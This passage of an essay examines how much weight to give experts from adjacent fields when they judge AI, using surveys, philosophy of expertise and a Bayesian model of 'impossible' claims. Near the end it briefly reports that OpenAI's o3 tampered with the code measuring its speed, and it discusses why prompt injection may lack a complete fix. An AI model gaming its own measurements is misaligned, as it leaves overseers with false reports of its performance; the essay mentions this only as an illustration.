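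Participants also predicted how their own group would answer. On one question, the AI research and policy experts predicted that their group's median answer would be 32%, but it was 50%. The philosophers, scientists and social scientists predicted 33.2% for their group, and it was 35%. Few people answered, but the result is a reason for caution when an AI expert describes what most people in the field believe.

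None of these surveys reports computer security specialists as a separate group.

### Does knowledge cause concern?

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they have not read the safety literature. Grace and colleagues found a similar link between how much people had thought about AI risk and how concerned they were, but point out that people may think about the risk because they are already worried. Both explanations fit the correlation, and both could be true.

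The samples give some support to the self-selection explanation. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample had joined an AI safety fellowship, and people rarely do that unless they already think the problem matters. Self-selection can also affect who builds AI, because people who think it is dangerous may avoid that career.

There is some evidence that information changes minds, at least briefly. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard by Soares, who argued that advanced AI would cause human extinction. Nine of the 15 people who had heard little about the subject raised their estimates of the risk, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. But the study had no comparison group, and the audience had chosen to attend.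 Soares also co-wrote the study, so some people may have given the answer they thought he wanted.

Before the talk, attendees who knew more about AI risk were not significantly more worried than those who knew less. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge causes concern. But people who knew little and were not worried probably did not attend, which could hide a link in the general population.

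In his survey, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI, and found no significant difference between the groups in how their views changed. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, and they read for a few minutes.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to recruit machine learning specialists without mentioning AI risk, then randomly assign them to paid courses of equal length. One course would teach the case for AI risk, another the best criticisms of it, and a third an unrelated topic. The researchers would ask participants for probabilities before the course, just after it and a year later. If the first group ended up about as worried as people who had sought out the same material, information would explain most of the link. If that group's estimates barely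 changed, self-selection would be the better explanation.

Such a study would need far more people than Field had. Each group would need about 385 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share who put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. The course on criticisms is necessary because a good teacher can persuade people of something false. If each course moved people towards its own conclusion, the experiment would have measured persuasion. A cheaper study could ask new doctoral students about AI risk before they choose a topic, then see which of them go into safety research.

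### Are the people who build AI good judges of its effects?

Some critics compare AI developers to a master printing-press mechanic in Gutenberg's time, who had no special insight into how cheap books would change Europe. Likewise, knowing how a nuclear bomb works does little to help a person predict how rival governments will behave. Decades before anyone could build such a weapon, the novelist Wilkie Collins imagined that fear of annihilation might keep the peace.

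But inventors sometimes foresee the consequences well. In June 1945 James Franck and other scientists on the atomic bomb project told the American government that using the bomb without warning would lead to an arms race. Neither a few examples like this nor a list of failed predictions can show how often inventors are right.

Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make educated guesses about AI's future, because they know the technology and have watched it progress. Grace and colleagues concede that these researchers may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the relevant non-technical factors.

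For the opposing view, Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who writes that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert." Field's results fit this view, since many people who publish on machine learning had barely heard of the main ideas in AI safety. In the 2023 survey, 55% of AI researchers said people's concerns about AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. They may be right about the public, but many researchers also seem unfamiliar with the more careful arguments.

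The scenario fixed what AI could do in 2030, so AI experts' knowledge of how fast it improves gave them little advantage in forecasting growth for that year. The 2030 forecasts still depended on how quickly firms would adopt AI, which is a question for economists, and many of them expected adoption to lag. The 2050 forecasts also depend on twenty more years of AI progress, which the scenario left open and which AI experts may understand better than economists do.

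People who build AI also have a stake in whether it is seen as dangerous. If that led them to play down the danger, industry researchers should report less risk than academics. In the 2023 survey, the two groups gave the same median estimate, although academics who work on AI also depend on the field's reputation for grants and students.

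## How much weight to give an expert in an adjacent field

Someone who wants to know what AI can do will usually hear from several experts who disagree, and will know less about the subject than any of them. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts:

- the arguments each one gives, and how well each answers the other
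- how many other experts agree with each
- what people qualified to judge expertise think of them, which includes their degrees and other credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice has for judging the expert. A novice today cannot check an astronomer's claim that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it was true. After enough such successes, a novice can conclude that astronomers know something other people don't. But an adjacent expert's track record usually comes from another field. A chemist may have predicted hundreds of reactions correctly without ever making a checkable prediction about a language model.

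The other signs are less reliable. A novice who cannot judge the technical premises of a debate can still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, though a quick, smooth reply may only show practice at debating. A novice can more easily find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to see.

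Agreement adds weight only if the experts are at least partly independent. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. Goldman proves a more general result. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H and expert Y agrees. Y's agreement is further evidence for H only if

P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes H, and H is false)

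Two experts who have never met can fail this test if the same teachers taught them the same mistake.

### Talking about a field and working in it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish kinds of expertise by how people acquire them. Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work. Interactional expertise is fluency in its technical language, which a person can gain by talking at length with people who do the work. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) propose that a person could in principle become so fluent that no conversation would distinguish them from someone who does the work.

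Collins developed the idea while studying gravitational-wave physicists. By 2000 he could argue with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, about whether noise measurements on a 40-metre prototype were enough to justify detectors four kilometres long. Collins, drawing on the views of a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, thought they were not. Barish answered that the prototype was already quiet enough and that the rest was engineering. They disagreed about how much knowledge of an older machine carried over to a newer one. The full-size detectors reached their design sensitivity in 2005, so Barish was right. Collins knew enough to take part in the argument, but that did not make his conclusion as good as Barish's.

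Referred expertise is expertise from one field that a person uses in another. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, distinguish using it to make a technical contribution to the new field, which requires at least interactional expertise in that field, from using it to judge the people there, which may not. For example, an experienced research manager knows that scientists often insist their own approach is simple and ready to use and everyone else's will fail, and can allow for this in any field. An adjacent expert may therefore be good at noticing that an AI company is overselling its model without having any special insight into what the model can do.

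Reviewers of their work found two weaknesses in the scheme. Physics World's *spot the physicist* says that a physicist from another specialty would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could talk like a specialist, because the physicist has experience of mathematics, instruments and data. This supports giving adjacent experts more weight. A reviewer in American Scientist thought the scheme worked better for problems where one specialty is clearly relevant than for those where several compete. Several compete over the danger from AI, since machine learning, computer security, economics and politics each cover part of it.

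### Trespassers and neighbours

Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls a question "hybridized" if answering it well takes evidence or skills from more than one field. Ballantyne argues that experts who know only one of those fields, and realize this, should lower their confidence unless they have a good defence, such as showing that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that their own evidence settles the question, or that their skills transfer to the other field.

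Ballantyne thinks these defences rarely succeed, and reviews experiments on the transfer of skills. In one, from 1941, schoolboys in Cincinnati shot at an underwater target. Boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth, because the same law applied at both depths. In another, researchers slipped a nonsense question into a set of mathematics problems, asking how old a ship's captain is if the ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. About three-quarters of the children gave a number. The boys were using a constraint shared by both tasks, whereas these children were carrying over an assumption that every question in a mathematics lesson has a numerical answer.

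Ballantyne does allow experts to make conditional claims. An economist who says how much output would grow if AI did half of all office work is still doing economics. But economics alone is not enough to determine whether AI will do that much.

Some philosophers find this picture too hostile. One reply, called "epistemic neighborliness", is that many fields overlap, and experts can often judge the part of a neighbour's work that falls in the overlap. For example, a blood specialist in charge of a patient may reject a cancer specialist's advice to give a bone marrow transplant because the patient is too malnourished for it, without claiming to know more about cancer. On this view, an expert's authority depends on how much the two fields overlap on the particular question. A computer security specialist would have a lot of authority on whether an AI assistant will leak a password, and less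 on whether future models will develop goals of their own.

Boundaries between fields can also protect bad ideas. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* (Noahpinion), the economist Noah Smith asks who gets to define those boundaries. AI safety researchers and sceptical machine learning researchers could each call the other group trespassers.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognized. But they usually lack the practical knowledge, which comes from long experience in a field, of whom to defer to and when to be cautious about dissenting. For example, an outsider who reads that a model has a record score on a benchmark may not know to ask whether the test questions were in its training data.

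### Whether a novice can use these tests

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) argues that Goldman's signs fail when people need them most. To tell whether a field's members agree independently, a novice would have to know how they normally rely on one another's work, and that takes expertise. A well-funded group of dissenters can find people with excellent credentials, train them to debate, and dispute the other side's track record. Levy thinks people mostly use the signs to extend trust they already have, for example from a university to the researchers it employs. Someone who trusts the wrong institutions will therefore apply the same signs and end up trusting the wrong experts.

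Levy would rather improve the institutions that people rely on. Simpson and Handfield (2025) sympathize with that aim, but they read his earlier book as claiming that it is rational to defer to apparent authorities without question, and they object to that claim. Levy (2025) replied in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism* that they had misread the book and that his view does not require uncritical deference.

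Levy is persuasive about disputes in which one side is trying to deceive. But a sincere expert will usually answer questions, and some useful questions take no expertise to ask. In 1943 the British rocket specialists assumed a solid fuel without saying so, and anyone could have asked them what fuel they had in mind. A novice could not have judged whether a liquid fuel would work, but would have known to ask someone who worked with liquid fuels.

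### What "impossible" is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that a new technology will ever be able to do a certain thing, and then an expert in the older technology says it never will. The listener should give that statement more weight if the constraints the expert knows about also apply to the new technology.

Suppose the expert says "impossible" 90% of the time when the thing is impossible and 10% of the time when it is possible. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so a listener who starts out 50% confident that the thing is impossible should become 90% confident.

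Suppose the older technology's constraints do not carry over, but the expert still reasons from them and says "impossible" 90% of the time, whether or not the thing is possible. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the expert's answer tells the listener nothing about whether it is possible.

The listener usually does not know which case applies. If each is equally likely, the chance of hearing "impossible" about something possible is

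0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5

The chance of hearing it about something impossible is still 0.9, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Belief in impossibility rises only from 50% to 64%.

Now suppose that ten experts with the same training all say "impossible". If their constraints carry over and they make mistakes independently, all ten will be wrong together only once in ten billion times. But if the constraints do not carry over, all ten are reasoning from the same false limit. They will then agree about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) whether or not the thing is possible. The ratio is

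0.9¹⁰ / (0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 2

The other nine experts have moved the listener from 64% to 67%.

For any number of experts n, and any chance q that the constraints carry over, the ratio is

0.9ⁿ / (q × 0.1ⁿ + (1 − q) × 0.9ⁿ)

Dividing the top and bottom by 0.9ⁿ gives

1 / (q × (1/9)ⁿ + (1 − q))

As n grows, (1/9)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, and the ratio approaches a ceiling of

1 / (1 − q)

More skilled experts would reach the ceiling sooner, but they could not raise it. Only a higher q can do that.

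| Chance that the constraints carry over (q) | Ratio for one expert | Belief after one expert | Ceiling on the ratio | Belief at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 55% | 1.25 | 56% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 64% | 2 | 67% |
| 90% | 5 | 83% | 10 | 91% |
| 99% | 8.3 | 89% | 100 | 99% |

A second expert helps more if they come from a different field. If two experts have unrelated training, and each has an independent 50% chance of knowing constraints that carry over, their ratios multiply to 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, which raises the listener's confidence to 76%. With the same 50% chance, no number of experts who share the same training could raise it that far.

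The result is quite different when the expert in the older technology says that the thing *is* possible. With q at 50%, the expert says this half the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false. That ratio of 5 raises belief that the thing is possible from 50% to 83%. The writer Arthur C. Clarke said that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right to call something possible, and very probably wrong to call it impossible. The calculation supports the first half of this rule but not the second. The ratio for "impossible" never falls below 1, whatever q is, so an expert's denial is never a reason to think the thing will work.

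The 90% and 10% figures are invented. The model assumes that experts whose constraints do not carry over have no useful judgment. An able person can often still recognize a bad design, so these experts deserve somewhat more weight than the table gives them.

### Questions to ask

The hard part is estimating q. Four questions help:

- Which constraint does the argument rest on? If an expert cannot name one, it is hard to tell whether there is anything to carry over.
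- Does that constraint bind the successor? This is a narrower question than whether the expert is right, and a successor expert can often answer it. Laws of physics and rules of arithmetic nearly always carry over, but limits on cost, speed or patience often don't.
- How much has the expert worked with the successor? Recent experience helps most with facts about what current systems do. It is a weaker guide to forecasts, since adjacent experts were not reliably worse than successor experts in the forecasts of AI that researchers have scored.
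- Which kind of judgment is it: feasibility, size or timing, consequences, or defence? The same person can deserve a different q for each. Kistiakowsky was right that the explosive lenses would work, but his bet on the bomb's yield was far too low.

### Three statements about AI

The first statement, a December 2025 warning by the security specialist David C that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, deserves a lot of weight. He explicitly argues that a complete fix needs a reliable boundary between instructions and data, which current language models lack. He also knows these models well enough to have rejected the comparison with SQL injection that many of his colleagues were making.

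His judgment is about defence, where security specialists have a long and checkable record. A reasonable value for q is 90%, which on its own would move a listener from 50% to 83%. Evidence from a second field also supports him, since machine learning researchers using adaptive attacks got past all twelve defences they tested in 2025. The main doubt is how long the constraint will last. Someone may build a model that keeps instructions and data apart, which is a good reason for him to say "may".

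The second statement, from an economist, needs dividing. Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, published *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* in the journal *Economic Policy* in January 2025. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is the total for the decade, not a yearly rate. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks that AI will take over or assist by the average saving on each:

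4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

The formula applies to electricity as much as to AI. If a technology makes a small share of tasks somewhat cheaper, the whole economy cannot gain much more than that share times the saving. Economists are the right people to trust about this, which is, in Ballantyne's terms, a conditional claim within economics.

The two numbers in the formula deserve less weight than the formula itself. Acemoglu got the 4.6% by taking the roughly 20% of tasks that researchers thought language models could affect and assuming that 23% of those would be worth automating within ten years. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, an older use of AI with different costs. The savings estimate came from experiments with early chat assistants. If AI reached three times as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the same formula would give about 4%. The 0.66% figure therefore deserves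 little weight, perhaps a q of 20%, even though the formula deserves high weight. A low figure could still be right, because firms have usually been slow to reorganize around new technologies, and AI does not remove every cause of that delay.

The third statement comes from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who argued in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that AI is unlikely to become conscious along its current path because consciousness probably depends on being alive. He stated this constraint clearly and said he would be less doubtful if AI became more like a brain or a living thing.

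Nobody can yet check whether the constraint applies to machines. Every undisputed case of consciousness is a living animal that also processes information with a brain, so we cannot tell from the known cases whether life or information processing matters. Seth knows far more about brains than AI engineers do, but neither he nor they have a test for machine consciousness. If q is 50%, his statement moves a listener from 50% to 64%, and unanimous agreement from a profession with the same training could add only three more points.

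An expert's judgment that an AI system is not conscious does not show that the system is harmless, though listeners may conclude that it does. When OpenAI's o3 tampered with the code that measured its speed, the result was the same whether or not the model felt anything.

These values of q are estimates, and another careful reader might choose different ones. But the disagreement would be about a specific question, such as whether a study of computer vision is a good guide to language models.

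### Dismissing experts too easily

Anyone can object that an expert knows only the old case. Levy describes dissenters who accuse experts of confusing a new case with earlier ones, and the defenders of cold fusion said much the same about nuclear physicists. If this objection were enough by itself to make q small, people could dismiss any expert's judgment about anything new.

A low q, the probability that the expert's knowledge carries over to the new technology, needs evidence. The critic should name a premise that was true of the old technology and give some reason to think it is false of the new one. For the V-2, Lubbock could point to a working pump. The defenders of cold fusion also named a premise but found no good evidence against it, so the physicists' objection kept nearly all its weight. Wrongly discounting a good expert can cause a large error. If the true value of q is 90% and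 a listener uses 20%, the listener will be 55% confident when the evidence supports 83%.

A listener who discounts an expert has to rely on other evidence, such as the current trend or the opinion of people who work with the new technology. When q is zero, the listener's belief stays where that evidence had put it and does not move to the opposite of what the expert said.

People rarely look for outdated assumptions in arguments they like, so the test has to apply to both sides. In the eight-week debate on AI risk, the worried participants reasoned partly from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. That argument also applies an older case to a new one. Evolution shaped humans to compete for food and territory, while companies train AI systems and choose what to reward. It is as fair to ask whether the comparison holds despite that difference as to ask whether Acemoglu's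 23% still holds after the change from computer vision to language models. One safeguard is to write down a value for q after learning what an expert's argument rests on but before learning which conclusion it supports.

### When the stakes are high

The severity of a possible outcome does not make it more likely. Ballantyne gives the example of a mechanic who has a five-minute test for an engine fault and another that takes hours. If the quick test is reliable and finds nothing, the mechanic can reasonably believe that the engine is sound. An owner who is about to drive across a desert may still want the longer test for practical reasons, but the planned trip does not make it more likely that the engine has the fault.

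Collins and colleagues make the same distinction with an imaginary case. Physicists had rejected a claim that strong gravitational waves were reaching the Earth. Suppose someone then suggested that such waves, combined with power lines, caused cancer. This would give physicists no new reason to believe in the waves, but it might give a government a reason to take a very unlikely claim more seriously.

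A simple rule shows when the stakes matter. If a precaution would fully prevent some harm, it is worth taking when

probability of harm × size of harm > cost of precaution

Suppose an adjacent expert says that a certain AI system could not possibly help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and two listeners had each put the chance that it could at 50%. One thinks the expert would be 9 times as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false, and so lowers the chance to 10%. The other thinks the expert would be only 1.8 times as likely, and lowers it to 36%. If the harm would be 100 times as bad as the burden of the precaution, the precaution is worth taking at any probability above 1%, so both listeners should take it even if they still disagree about the expert. If the harm would be only five times as bad, the threshold is 20%, and whether they should take the precaution depends on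 how much weight they give the expert.

The first listener should not raise the 10% to 36% just because an epidemic would be a disaster. The rule already accounts for the size of the harm, so raising the probability would count it twice. Precautions can also do harm, including to the people they are meant to protect. For example, the British plan to protect Londoners from the V-2 would have uprooted 100,000 of them because of a warhead estimate that was about ten times too high.
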